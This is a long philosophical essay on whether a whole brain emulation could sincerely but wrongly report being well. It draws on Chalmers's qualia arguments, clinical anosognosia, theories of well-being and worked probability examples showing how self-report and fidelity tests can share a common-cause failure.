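5. If they vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron could switch off a whole field of experience, and putting it back could switch the field on again. No known law of nature contains such a jump.
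6. If they faded, a patient halfway through would have faint experiences and insist that they were vivid.
7. It is very unlikely that a rational, conscious person could be so wrong. So the experiences do not fade, and Robot is conscious after all.

Chalmers calls the patient at the halfway stage Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He may complain about the noise when he hears only a distant rumble, and about a throbbing headache when he feels only the mildest twinge. Chalmers claims that a case like Joe's is implausible in the actual world, though he does not claim it is logically impossible. His reason is that conscious beings can generally judge their own experiences accurately unless they are distracted or irrational.

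John Searle had imagined a more frightening outcome, in which a patient goes blind as the chips go in and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. The patient has true beliefs about his experience but cannot control what he says, so his report is not sincere. Chalmers replies that a new belief or a feeling of horror would need some corresponding change in the brain's organisation, which by assumption has not changed. This reply does not apply to an impaired emulation, because its organisation has changed. Someone could therefore worry that a damaged copy would be sincerely mistaken about being well, or that it would know it was suffering but be unable to say so.

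Even if the fading qualia argument works, it shows only that Robot feels something. Robot might still feel miserable where Chalmers would feel content. Chalmers's dancing qualia argument is supposed to rule this out. Suppose a silicon circuit produced blue experiences where the matching part of the brain produced red ones. Surgeons could install it as a backup, with a switch between the two. Flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again, but the person would notice nothing, because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals from either circuit. Chalmers finds it even harder to believe that a rational person who was paying attention could miss such a dramatic change.

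Anyone relying on a perfect copy's statement that it is not suffering needs this second argument, because it matters whether the copy's experiences are pleasant or unpleasant. Chalmers considered it the stronger of the two arguments in 1995, but Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025) reports that he has since changed his mind.

### Chalmers's answer about blindness denial

One objection is that if people with Anton's syndrome can be massively wrong about their visual experience, Joe could be too. Chalmers accepts that these patients probably have no visual experiences, but he denies that they are fully rational. When a system's belief formation is impaired, he writes, "anything goes", and it might believe that it is Napoleon or that the moon is pink. Joe's thinking works as well as Chalmers's own, and he does not confabulate. Chalmers's claim therefore covers only rational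 systems with unimpaired cognitive mechanisms.

This limit excludes many of the emulations that people would worry about most. If errors in an emulation's scan or model have changed how its parts affect one another, it is not a functional isomorph of the original. In a note on Searle, Chalmers says that his principle "does not even come into play" for a silicon system that fails to duplicate the original's organisation. He was not discussing flawed emulations, but the point applies to them fairly directly. His argument gives some reason to trust a perfect copy as much as one would have trusted the original, but no reason to trust an impaired one. If the damage affects how the copy forms beliefs, then by his answer about blindness denial it could be wrong about anything, including its own suffering.

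Even a perfect copy could be wrong about its own condition. A functional isomorph of a patient with Anton's syndrome would wrongly deny being blind, just as the patient does.

The argument also doesn't show that an impaired emulation would be wrong. One that had lost only its skill at the piano might judge its own feelings well. But we would need evidence that its judgement was intact before believing it, and such evidence is harder to get than "anything goes" suggests. Patients who deny their paralysis do not usually have delusions about who they are, and an emulation with a similarly narrow fault might be hard to distinguish from Joe in conversation. This is no objection to Chalmers, who stipulates that Joe is unimpaired, but the makers of a real emulation would have to find out whether it was.

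### Replies to Chalmers

Several philosophers think the argument fails even for perfect copies. Mogensen recounts Ned Block's argument that Joe does have a pathology, because the processes he uses to examine his own experience are misfiring. Chalmers can deny this by defining pathology in terms of functional organisation, which is normal in Joe's case, but that assumes much of what he set out to prove. Mogensen thinks someone may find a way to fix this weakness. He adds that Chalmers needs to explain why it is so much harder to accept that Joe could be blind without noticing than to accept that people with Anton's syndrome are.

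Mogensen's reply tries to avoid attributing any such error to Joe. He assumes that consciousness can have borderline cases, and that an experience is a single pattern of activity across the brain whose parts are conscious only because they belong to the whole. He also supposes that only a pattern of brain activity can be conscious. As the surgeons replace neurons with chips, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as brain activity. Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, bit by bit. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze statue on the pedestal, but there is definitely no bronze statue of anyone else. In the same way, it becomes indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he definitely has no fainter one, so he is never definitely conscious and badly wrong about his experience.

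Mogensen acknowledges that both assumptions are controversial. But rejecting the second one may not help Chalmers. A leading alternative is Victor Lamme's theory that activity within small regions at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. A person may be unable to report this activity, so even a healthy brain could contain experiences that its owner cannot describe. Anyone who accepts Lamme's theory therefore has reason to doubt Chalmers's premise that conscious beings generally judge their experiences accurately. If something similar were true of pain, even people without brain damage could suffer without reporting it, but neither Mogensen nor Lamme's theory of vision establishes this.

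In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Schwitzgebel observes that the argument is aimed at people who are unsure whether Robot is conscious. These people do not accept Robot's own claim that it is, so they have no good reason to accept the same claim from a patient who is almost entirely silicon, or from one with slightly more neurons. They could extend their trust in ordinary humans forward along the series or their doubts about Robot backward, and nothing in the argument determines where to stop.

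Schwitzgebel uses a deliberately simple model to explain how Joe might go wrong. In the model, one part of the brain checks on experience by sending queries to the others, such as a query to the visual areas about whether they are producing an experience of red. Even if those areas are now silicon and produce no experience, they send back the signal living tissue would have sent, and Joe concludes that he sees red. He is like someone with good eyesight looking at a red tree through a device that turns the light green.

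A post on the philosophy blog Vacchablogga argues that no experiment could confirm the premise that rational beings with no functional pathology cannot be systematically wrong about their experiences. A sceptic can accept a narrower principle, limited to beings that have always been made of the same material as humans. Every healthy person who judges their experience correctly supports both principles equally. Replacing someone's neurons would not show which principle was true, because the patient would report no change in either case, as Chalmers himself predicts.

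The post also suggests that we may not have much evidence even about ordinary humans, since we mainly learn what people experience by asking them. It discusses a few independent checks, such as whether someone's answers are consistent and whether their behaviour fits what they say. If someone winced and screamed while judging that nothing felt unpleasant, that would be good evidence of error, but only if we trusted our reading of the screams more than their word.

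David Duffy, in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, suggests hypnosis as a more realistic case than Joe. One person with a hand in ice water says it is painful, a hypnotised person says it is painful but doesn't hurt, and another hypnotised person says it isn't painful. The hypnotised people might be denying a pain that shows in a racing heart, they might not be attending to the pain, or the signals might never have reached awareness. Duffy does not say how to choose between these explanations, and the people's reports alone would not be enough to decide.

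The best defence of Chalmers's premise may be that giving it up leads to scepticism about ourselves. If a rational, unimpaired being could be systematically wrong about its experiences, it is unclear how any of us could rule out being wrong in the same way. Vacchablogga accepts that this could justify assuming the premise to develop a theory of consciousness, but not to decide whether to upload oneself. A chemist might have to make an untested assumption to develop a drug, but that would not make the drug safe to take.

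On balance, the argument modestly supports believing what a perfect copy says about its feelings, mostly because the alternatives are strange. The objections from Schwitzgebel and Vacchablogga are hard to answer without assuming that a mind's material makes no difference to what it feels. Even a complete answer to them would not extend Chalmers's argument to an impaired emulation.

### Replacing the brain and asking along the way

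The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed turning the thought experiment into a "chip test". Doctors temporarily suppress activity in a small part of someone's brain and have a silicon chip take over its function. The person then examines their own experience and says whether anything is missing. The doctors stop if the person notices a loss, and otherwise go on to another part. Replacing the whole brain without any noticed loss would count as strong evidence that the chips can support consciousness.

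Schneider thinks the chips will differ from neurons at a small scale, whereas Chalmers assumes they match in every detail. She also thinks a failure might be the engineers' fault, so only repeated failures would suggest that silicon itself is unsuitable.

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that the test has an "audience problem". Anyone who needs the test already doubts that a fully silicon brain's report of being conscious can be trusted. They should also doubt the report of someone whose brain is mostly silicon, and it is not clear why that doubt should disappear for someone with fewer chips.

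Udell and Schwitzgebel imagine a chip replacing a brain region that normally produces the feeling of thirst. The chip sends the usual signals to the processes that monitor experience. The person carefully introspects and concludes, "Yes, I'm still feeling thirsty". Udell and Schwitzgebel note that this would happen whether or not the chip produced any feeling, because the engineers built it to send those signals. Replacing the brain slowly does not solve the problem, and they suggest that gradual changes may be easier to miss.

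They also consider the view that genuine introspection cannot be wrong. Someone who accepts this view but doubts silicon consciousness will say that a fully silicon brain is not really introspecting when it calls itself conscious. That leaves open whether the half-replaced person is introspecting or doing something that only looks like it. The person would say the same words in either case, so the test fails even if genuine introspection is infallible.

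Clinical cases of anosognosia suggest another way the test could fail, though this inference is not part of Udell and Schwitzgebel's criticism. A poorly made chip might disrupt both an experience and the person's ability to notice its absence. The person would then report no change, as the patient with a paralysed arm does. The test would also be hard to apply to an emulation made by slicing and imaging a dead brain, because nobody would be awake during the change to report on it. A successful chip test on another person would show at most that the hardware could support experience, not that a particular scan was free of errors.

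### What it would mean to be well

Whether an emulation can be wrong when it says "I am well" also depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers disagree about what that is and about how much authority people have over their own well-being.

Hedonism is the theory that well-being consists of pleasant feelings and the absence of unpleasant ones. On this view, a sincere report of being well can be false if judgements about feelings can be wrong. A report about a longer period, such as the past week, also depends on remembering that period and weighing its good and bad parts, and either step can go wrong. An emulation with damaged memory might spend a night in terror, forget it by morning and truthfully say that it feels calm now. If it added that it had been fine since yesterday, it would be wrong, even if nobody can be mistaken about a current feeling.

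A second theory holds that people are well off if they are satisfied with their lives as a whole. Judging that one's life is going well is a large part of being satisfied with it, so a sincere judgement partly makes itself true. By this measure, a woman who does not know she has dementia and rates her life highly is doing well, even if her daughter disagrees. The same would be true of an impaired emulation that was content with its life, even if its contentment depended on a false belief that its abilities and memories were intact.

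L. W. Sumner found this too generous. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) he argued that satisfaction counts as well-being only if it is informed and the person's own, so manipulation or ignorance of important facts can undermine it. A natural test is to tell the person the missing facts and see whether they are still satisfied. This works for a man who does not know that his wife is unfaithful, but it may not work for a patient with anosognosia, who may hear the facts and not believe them. An emulation with a similar fault might also be told its test results and still say it was well, without taking in the information it would need for its satisfaction to count as well-being.

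The desire theory holds that people are well off to the extent that they get what they want. People have some authority about what they want, but much less about whether they have got it. Suppose a blind grandmother with Anton's syndrome wants to see her grandchildren's faces and believes that she does. She may feel happy and satisfied with her life, but her desire is unfulfilled and her report that she sees them is false. Similarly, an emulation that wants above all to remember its late husband accurately would be worse off if it had confabulated half of the marriage, even if the false memories were happier than the true ones.

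The desire theory also gives a plausible account of pain asymbolia. Pain is bad for most people at least partly because they want it to stop, so a patient who has no such wish may not be worse off for feeling it. But damage to an emulation could change its desires as well as its abilities. If a pianist's emulation could no longer play and no longer cared, the theory might imply that losing the skill did not harm it, unless the pianist's earlier desires still mattered. The emulation could sincerely tell her family that it had everything it wanted, though they might well think the loss had harmed it.

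## Could an emulation be damaged in the same way?

An emulation could probably have faults that made it sincerely but wrongly report being well, though most of the errors its makers are likely to introduce would have more obvious effects. Nobody has observed a damaged human emulation, so both claims are inferences from what engineers expect to go wrong and from what happens to people with brain damage.

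Even a flawless copy could develop a mental disorder. Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023) argue in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?* that all mental functions are functions of the brain, that human brains are prone to mental disorders, and that an emulation by definition reproduces the brain's functions. They conclude that an emulation would be prone to the same disorders. The argument doesn't cover causes outside the brain's own functions, such as strokes, which an emulation without simulated blood vessels couldn't have. But a faithful copy would inherit the arrangement that makes anosognosia possible, in which the processes behind an ability are partly separate from those that detect its loss.

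Krzanowski and Krzanowski name flaws in construction as another source of disorders but say they won't pursue the point. Linssen and Koene warn that cheap emulations could make people prone to mental disorders or create disorders not found in nature. They cite Krzanowski and Krzanowski, but that paper's argument is about accurate copies, so the warning is a plausible guess. Neither paper discusses anosognosia.

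### How errors get into an emulation

The software that traces nerve fibres can miss synapses or add false ones. Linssen and Koene mention the map of a fruit fly larva's brain, where manual checks suggested that the software had left out some real connections. The brain probably stores memories in its connections, so they expect such gaps to erase or distort memories. The emulation would then seem to have retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury. Damage to the brain's pain pathways sometimes causes people pain in uninjured parts of the body, and a false connection could conceivably do the same to an emulation.

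The scan may also have gaps. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2008 for the Future of Humanity Institute, expects distortions, noise and occasional lost data, and lists filling in missing data as one of the software's tasks. If a block of tissue is ruined, the software has to estimate what was there, and may fill the gap with something typical of human brains. The replacement might work well enough but lack what was particular to that person.

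A brain's chemistry is harder to copy than its wiring. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electron microscopes show very little about which transmitters a synapse uses, which receptors pick them up or which ion channels a neuron has, although these determine how strong a connection is and how readily a cell fires. Recordings of brain activity often can't supply the missing values, because more than one set of values fits the same recordings. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that adjust how large groups of neurons respond.

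This omission matters because neuromodulators affect mood, motivation and wakefulness. Even small differences in them can have measurable effects. Linssen and Koene give the example of a gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. One common variant of the gene is associated with better working memory.

Other errors come from attempts to reduce computation. A detailed model may divide each neuron into thousands of compartments, and merging them reduces the computation needed but gradually makes the model less accurate. There is no established rule for how few compartments are too few. Some models store numbers with eight bits or fewer, which allows at most 256 values. Modelers may also choose long time steps because halving the step typically doubles the computation, but long steps can make neurons fire in false synchrony. Linssen and Koene add that errors with subtle individual effects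 may have large effects in combination.

A model might also leave out how synapses change with experience. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap says the result would probably be "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", meaning it could not form lasting new memories. The roadmap also suggests that working memory may depend on continuing activity rather than changed synapses, so such an emulation might still manage a short conversation.

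Finally, Gizmodo argues that an emulated brain could not function properly without a simulated body and environment. The roadmap distinguishes an adequate body, which gives the brain enough correct signals to act, from a convincing one, which feels nearly or wholly like the original. It predicts that an adequate body will be enough for early emulations, and suggests that simulating pain from inflammation may be unnecessary. An emulation in such a body could truthfully say that nothing hurt and still be frightened or miserable.

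### Four emulations and what they would say

Suppose examiners ask four fluent emulations how they feel. Each emulation's affect may be normal or disturbed, and the processes that register affect and turn it into a report may be normal or impaired. For simplicity, "disturbed" here means that the emulation feels bad when the original person would not have. The table is an inference from the clinical cases.

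| Affect | Self-monitoring and report intact | Self-monitoring and report damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Says it is well, and is right | May say it is well and happen to be right, or may complain of distress it does not feel |
| Disturbed | Says it feels bad, and is right | May sincerely say it is well when it is not |

An emulation with normal affect and intact monitoring might say, "I can't remember my wedding, but I feel fine." Its makers would learn that the copy was flawed and that it was not suffering.

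An emulation with disturbed affect and intact monitoring might say, "I'm frightened all the time and I don't know why." If the cause were a wrong setting for a neuromodulator, the emulation would have no event to point to. Its complaint would be true, though the examiners might find it puzzling.

An emulation with normal affect but damaged monitoring could report being well or unwell. It might say it was well only because the original person usually had been, and be right by luck, as a man with amnesia may be right that he had toast for breakfast. Or it might describe a terror it did not feel, since confabulations can be unpleasant, and its makers might then alter or shut down a contented person.

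An emulation would sincerely but falsely report being well only if its affect were disturbed and its monitoring were also damaged. The damage must keep the distress from reaching the processes that form the emulation's judgement of itself, and something else, such as an old belief, must supply the reassuring answer. If the monitoring were just erratic, the answers would probably change from day to day. If only the route from judgement to speech were broken, as in the patient Searle imagined, the report would be false but not sincere. And if, as some philosophers think, nobody can be wrong about their own suffering, a sincere false report of being well is impossible.

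Damage of this kind also requires two faults. If each affected one emulation in ten and they were independent, only one in a hundred would have both. But if a single error always caused both, one in ten would. In stroke patients, one blocked artery often causes both, so the risk for emulations depends heavily on whether a single error could do the same.

### Where the comparison holds

Language can survive damage elsewhere in the brain, as it usually does after a right-sided stroke. An emulation could also have fluent speech and disturbed feelings because scans capture wiring better than chemistry. Speech and mood each depend on both, but if the wiring were accurate and the chemistry only roughly right, speech might suffer less than mood, though this is speculative. Moderately wrong neuromodulator settings are more worrying than leaving neuromodulators out altogether, because leaving them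 out would probably disrupt wakefulness too, and a barely conscious emulation wouldn't report being well.

An emulation would also start with the original person's beliefs about their health and abilities. On the discovery account of anosognosia, a patient keeps such beliefs until evidence corrects them, and an emulation might meet less of that evidence. In a simple simulated world there may be no cup to drop and no stairs to fall down. When something did go wrong, the emulation would have a good excuse. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap says that new emulations may need time and effort to learn to use their unfamiliar bodies. A pianist who played badly would therefore naturally blame the simulated hands rather than a loss of skill, and her examiners might well agree.

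An emulation could also inherit pessimistic beliefs about its health. Because scanning would destroy the brain, many of the first people to undergo it might already be dying. The emulation of a woman who died of cancer might wake up convinced that it was ill, and keep saying so after the illness was gone. If she had expected the procedure to cure her, the emulation might be just as convinced that it was well. Either belief could persist despite evidence against it if the emulation's monitoring were damaged.

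The discovery account is about losses, though, so it applies better to missing pleasure than to present suffering. A blind patient may have to work out that he can't see, whereas severe pain is ordinarily hard to ignore. The emulation of a man who loved music might keep saying that it loved music until it listened to some and felt nothing.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Strokes damage particular parts of the brain, often on one side, while a modelling error may affect every neuron. A copy with faults throughout its brain would probably be confused, have seizures or say nothing, and nobody would mistake it for a healthy person. Seizures seem especially likely if the simulation's time steps are too long, because seizures involve many neurons firing together. An article about Sandberg's ideas, linked from MacSurfer, quotes the view that a simulated animal having the equivalent of an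 epileptic seizure is probably not conscious, but is getting closer to something worrisome.

*More neural damage*, a supplement to the science-fiction role-playing game Eclipse Phase, includes anosognosia among the disorders of people whose minds were uploaded in a hurry. It also says that seizures and partial paralysis would be far more common than some of the stranger conditions on its list, and that a person with one kind of damage is likely to have others. This is a reasonable guess, though a game is not evidence. If it is right, an emulation whose only fault was in its self-knowledge would be unusual.

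However, an error can be widespread and still be selective. If engineers have the wrong model for one kind of neuron or receptor, the emulation will be wrong wherever that kind occurs and right elsewhere. Linssen and Koene point out that a simulation makes it easy to replace every neuron of one type with another variant from a library. An error in that variant could affect mood and self-monitoring together, much as a blockage in one artery can impair both an ability and the awareness that it is impaired. Alcohol similarly acts throughout the brain, but a drunk man may talk fluently and insist that he is fit to drive.

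Tracing errors could also resemble the cut connections that Pacella and colleagues associated with anosognosia. A fibre that runs for 10 centimetres straight through sections 50 nanometres thick crosses two million of them. If the software had a one-in-a-million chance of losing the fibre at each section, it would follow only about 14% of such fibres to the end, compared with 98% of fibres one millimetre long.

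The error rate is invented for illustration, and proofreaders would catch many of the breaks. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe molecular labels that help software match the separated pieces of a neuron. But any remaining errors would tend to affect long connections, so each region might work well but communicate poorly with the others. That could weaken self-monitoring, but it could equally weaken language, which also depends on connections between distant areas.

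The condition could also last longer in an emulation. In the Swiss study, anosognosia had almost disappeared after six months, perhaps partly because a living brain recovers and patients have time to learn what they can't do. A wrong value in a model stays wrong until somebody changes it. An emulation that can learn may still discover the problem as patients do, but one that can't form memories will forget each correction. Linssen and Koene add that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it further.

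Engineers would have some advantages over doctors. They could correct a wrong setting once they found it, whereas nobody can restore tissue killed by a stroke. With enough computing power, they could also run the emulation faster than real time. If its unawareness faded with experience, they might wait hours instead of weeks, though an emulation that was suffering would still live through those weeks.

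The clinical evidence is also much stronger for false reports about abilities than for false reports about feelings. It therefore gives more reason to expect a damaged emulation to say wrongly that it can play the piano than to say wrongly that it is content.

### Which errors fit the clinical cases

The clinical cases are a good guide only if an emulation error leaves speech and reasoning mostly intact but disturbs a feeling or ability and damages the capacity to notice the disturbance. A moderately wrong setting for a receptor involved in both mood and self-monitoring could do this. So could a badly scanned or wrongly filled-in block in a region such as the insula, which processes signals from the body, or a partial loss of the long connections between such regions and the rest of the brain.

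A crude simulated body would probably not be enough to make an emulation deny its impairments, since loss of sensation alone does not make stroke patients deny their paralysis. It might contribute if the emulation's attention or reasoning were also impaired. Coarse simplifications throughout the brain and a complete inability to form memories are weaker parallels, because examiners would soon notice that something was wrong.

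Probably only a minority of errors would leave an emulation sincerely but wrongly reporting that it is well, but the makers' choices could make such errors more common among the emulations that remain in use. In *From Structure to Self*, Koene (2025) says that success in medical uses requires both cognitive ability and a preserved subjective sense of self, and lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection as an ethical problem. Discarding them might also create a practical problem, though Koene does not argue this. If 990 of 1,000 faulty versions had seizures, seemed confused or complained, and the other ten sincerely but wrongly said that they were well, makers who discarded every version with an obvious problem would keep those ten.

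Practice on animals would not remove this kind of fault. Live Science reports that scientists will probably try to emulate animals before humans. That should help them eliminate errors that cause seizures or paralysis. But animals can't say how they feel, so an error that affects only what a person says about their feelings could first appear in a human emulation.

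## Can one fault defeat the tests of fidelity and of well-being together?

One fault could defeat both tests to the extent that they rely on what the emulation says about itself. The well-being test is more vulnerable because an examiner can also check fidelity by watching what the emulation does.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument for this. Engineers writing about how to test emulations and neurologists writing about stroke patients supply its parts, and putting them together is an inference. It runs as follows:

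1. The test of fidelity and the test of well-being both rely partly on self-report.
2. A self-report is reliable only if the speaker's self-monitoring works.
3. Damage can impair self-monitoring and leave speech and reasoning mostly intact.
4. A single fault can impair the monitoring behind both "I am myself" and "I am well".
5. So a single fault could lead an emulation to say both things sincerely when both are false.

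The premises don't quite establish the conclusion, because the emulation's reports must also be false. A fault in monitoring is enough to make "I am myself" false, since the copy already differs from the original woman if she could notice her own losses and it can't. But a fault that affected only monitoring might leave the emulation content. "I am well" would be false only if the same fault also made it feel bad or took away something else its well-being depends on.

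### Are the premises true?

Linssen and Koene include self-report among their ways of scoring fidelity tests, but an engineer could drop the questionnaires and use only tasks and recordings. This works for memory and piano playing, but less well for personality and values, which psychologists measure largely by asking people about themselves. If she also dropped self-report from the test of well-being, she would lose most of her evidence for it.

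The claim that reliable reports need self-monitoring faces an objection from Wittgenstein. In the *Philosophical Investigations* he suggested that a child learns to say "it hurts" in place of crying, and that the words no more describe the pain than the crying did. If so, a person can report pain without first observing it. This is plausible for a sudden "ouch" but less so for "I've been fine since Tuesday", which requires the speaker to remember several days and judge them. Philosophers who think nobody can be wrong about a present feeling would also reject the argument as it applies to present suffering, though it would still apply to "I am myself".

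The clinical cases support the claim that damage can impair monitoring while sparing speech, but mostly for monitoring of abilities. They leave open whether an emulation would ever be in this condition. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of people. The company first sets many of her parameters to averages, then adjusts them by trial and error. At first her processing is so incoherent that it would be a stretch to say she has beliefs. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her thinking resembles dreaming or psychosis, and she plausibly has emotions. She thinks coherently only after about another million years.

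For most of this time Emma could not mislead anyone by saying she was well. At first she has no beliefs to express, and later she seems to be dreaming, so nobody would take her word for it. But her story suggests that engineers who adjust an emulation until it talks sense may leave the errors that don't spoil its conversation. Trial and error could then have the same effect as discarding versions with obvious faults. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly expect modellers to find gaps in a model from its discrepancies with the original. If the original was well and said so, an emulation that wrongly said the same would produce no discrepancy in its words. Neither paper discusses this possibility.

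The weakest premise is that one fault can impair the monitoring that both answers depend on. Stroke patients are often unaware of one deficit but aware of another. The Alzheimer's patients in Mograbi's experiment who misjudged their performance still reported their feelings correctly, which suggests that people monitor performance and feelings at least partly by separate processes. The lesion study that linked unawareness of blindness and unawareness of weakness to a common network gives the premise little support, because neither blindness nor weakness is a feeling.

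However, the premise doesn't require one monitoring process for everything. Two separate processes could fail together if both used a type of neuron that the engineers had modelled wrongly. This is plausible, but there is no evidence about how often it would happen.

### What a reassuring answer is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much an examiner could learn by asking emulations whether they are well. Suppose a company makes 1,000 emulations of three kinds, and the examiner asks each one.

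| Kind of emulation | Number | Chance of a reassuring answer | Reassure | Complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and well | 600 | 0.95 | 570 | 30 |
| Damaged and distressed, monitoring intact | 300 | 0.05 | 15 | 285 |
| Damaged and distressed, monitoring impaired | 100 | 0.90 | 90 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 675 | 325 |

For simplicity, the example leaves out damaged emulations that are content and faithful copies of unhappy people.

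An emulation that says it is well is one of the 675 in the fourth column. The chance that it is faithful and well is 570/675, or about 0.84. The chance that it is distressed with its monitoring intact is 15/675, or 0.02, and the chance that it is distressed with its monitoring impaired is 90/675, or 0.13. A reassuring answer is good news overall, because it lowers the chance of damage from 40% to 16%. But it raises the chance of distress with impaired monitoring from 10% to 13%, because it rules out nearly all the emulations that could tell they were suffering and hardly any of those that couldn't.

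A complaint is more informative than reassurance. Of the 325 emulations that complain, 295 (about 91%) are damaged. A complaint multiplies the odds of damage by about 15, while reassurance divides them by only about 3.6.

These results assume that an emulation with impaired monitoring will usually say it is well. An old belief in its own good health might lead it to say so, but confabulations can also be unpleasant. If these emulations said they were well only half the time, the chance of hidden distress after a reassuring answer would fall to 50/635, or about 8%. It would exceed the original 10% only if they said they were well more than 65% of the time.

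### Why a second answer may add nothing

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables two safeguards. A hospital may have two backup generators in case one breaks down, but if both draw fuel from the same tank, contaminated fuel can stop them both.

Suppose the examiner also asks each emulation whether it is still itself, and the chances of a reassuring answer are the same as before. If each emulation's two answers always agree, the second adds no information. The same 675 emulations give reassuring answers both times, and the chance that any given one of them is damaged is still 105/675, or about 16%.

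An examiner who treated the two answers as independent would be much more confident that the emulation was faithful. Damaged emulations give a reassuring answer 105 times out of 400, or 26.25% of the time, so she would calculate the chance of two reassuring answers as 0.2625 × 0.2625, or about 0.069. That is about 28 of the 400. For the faithful emulations she would calculate 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, which is about 542 of the 600. She would then put the chance of damage at 28/(28 + 542), or about 5%.

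The examiner's mistake is to apply the average rate of reassuring answers to every damaged emulation, when some nearly always complain and others nearly always reassure. Even if answers were independent within each kind of emulation, two reassuring answers would leave a 13% chance of damage. More questions would lower that chance only slowly. After ten reassuring answers in a row it would still be about 9%, whereas her method would put it at about two in a million.

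The next table varies the number of emulations with impaired monitoring while keeping the total number of damaged ones at 400.

| Impaired monitoring, out of 1,000 | Chance of damage if the two answers always agree | Chance if the examiner treats them as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 16% | 5% |
| 200 | 25% | 14% |

The examiner is always too confident, but her relative error is largest when impaired monitoring is rare. With 10 cases in 1,000, she underestimates the risk by a factor of about 13. Damaged emulations then nearly always complain, so she thinks two reassuring answers practically rule out damage.

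Some standard checks on a test would not reveal the problem. Linssen and Koene recommend splitting a test into halves and comparing the results, and say that tests of the same thing should correlate strongly. But an emulation that firmly but wrongly believed it was well would probably say so throughout, just as one that really was well would.

They also suggest running versions of a model with different settings, such as the length of the time steps, to check design decisions. The same comparison might reveal a common cause. If a version with shorter steps complained of misery while the standard version said it was well, the makers would have reason to suspect the standard settings. The comparison would not reveal an error in the scan, because both versions would contain it. Running a second version would also create another person who might be suffering.

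Comparing the emulation's neural activity with recordings from a living brain avoids self-report, but it could also have a common-cause problem. Zanichelli and colleagues expect researchers to use recordings both to fit a model and to judge it. They recommend testing a model on activity held back from the fitting, which helps show whether it has learned more than the data it was fitted to. But anything the recording method misses will be missing from the held-back data too. Calcium imaging, for example, is too slow to register individual spikes in many types of neuron, so a model could match such recordings well and still get the spikes wrong.

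### Asking the emulation to play the piano

An examiner can test an ability without relying on the subject's own report. She can ask a patient who denies his paralysis to lift his arm, or check whether a pianist's emulation plays as well as the original did. Such tests are the best reply to the argument, because impaired self-monitoring need not hide a bad performance from the examiner.

Suppose that faithful emulations in the example pass a piano test 95% of the time and damaged ones 20% of the time, whether or not their monitoring works. Of the 675 emulations that said they were well, about 542 faithful ones and 21 damaged ones would pass. The chance of damage after a reassuring answer and a pass would be 21/563, or about 4%, compared with 16% after two reassuring answers that always agree.

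But the test helps only if the damage affects piano playing. Suppose instead that the emulations with impaired monitoring play as well as the faithful ones, because their damage is confined to mood and the monitoring of mood. About 86 of the 90 that gave a reassuring answer would then pass, and an emulation that passed would still have about a 14% chance of being damaged. A larger set of tests would catch more kinds of damage, but it would still miss any kind that leaves every tested skill intact.

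There is no equally direct performance test for affect. A patient can show that his arm works by lifting it, but he can't show that he isn't suffering by smiling or getting on with his work, because unhappy people do both. Other signs of distress may carry some information, but an examiner has to interpret them.

Performance tests could still detect some distress indirectly. Misery can make people slow and distracted, so an unhappy emulation might do worse on a memory test than the original did. The examiner would then know that something was wrong, but she might attribute the low score to an error in modelling memory and not consider unhappiness.

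She could also reason from fidelity to well-being without asking the emulation anything. If the original was content and the emulation matches the original in every respect that anyone can test, the emulation is probably content too. This is a fair argument, but it assumes that the tests cover whatever produces contentment, that waking up without a biological body hasn't made the emulation unhappy, and that the original really was content. The evidence for that last assumption may be mostly what the original said.

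### Answers inherited from the original

An emulation's reports about itself may also depend on opinions the original held before the scan. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them. Of the 46 people invited, 22 replied. Thirteen mostly or fully expected emulation to amount to revival, with continuity of experience, while five leaned towards thinking it would not or were fairly sure it would not.

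One respondent commented that "identity is as identity does". A faithful copy of someone who was enthusiastic about surviving as an emulation would, by definition, keep expressing enthusiasm. A copy of someone with philosophical doubts would probably be uncomfortable and unhappy to learn what it was running on, unless the original had already accepted the idea.

If the respondent is right, "I'm still me, and I'm glad I did it" is weak evidence that an enthusiast's copy is faithful, because a damaged copy that had kept the enthusiast's opinions would say it too. Most of the first people to choose emulation would presumably be enthusiasts, so the makers of emulations could expect to hear this often. If an enthusiast's copy said something was wrong, that would be more informative, because the original's opinions did not predict it.

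A faithful copy of a sceptic might say "I'm not her" because the sceptic believed that no emulation could be her. In the example, only 5% of faithful emulations complain, so an emulation that complains has a 91% chance of being damaged. If half of all faithful emulations denied being the original when asked, for philosophical reasons, there would be 300 denials from faithful emulations and 295 from damaged ones. An emulation that denied being the original would then have about a 50% chance of being damaged. An examiner would therefore need to know what the original thought about emulation to interpret the answer.

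The original person may also have misjudged how they felt. Suppose a man has been mildly anxious for so many years that he no longer notices, and he sincerely tells everyone he is fine. A perfect copy of him would also be anxious and say it was fine. Its answers would match the questionnaires he filled in before he died, and his family would find it exactly like him.

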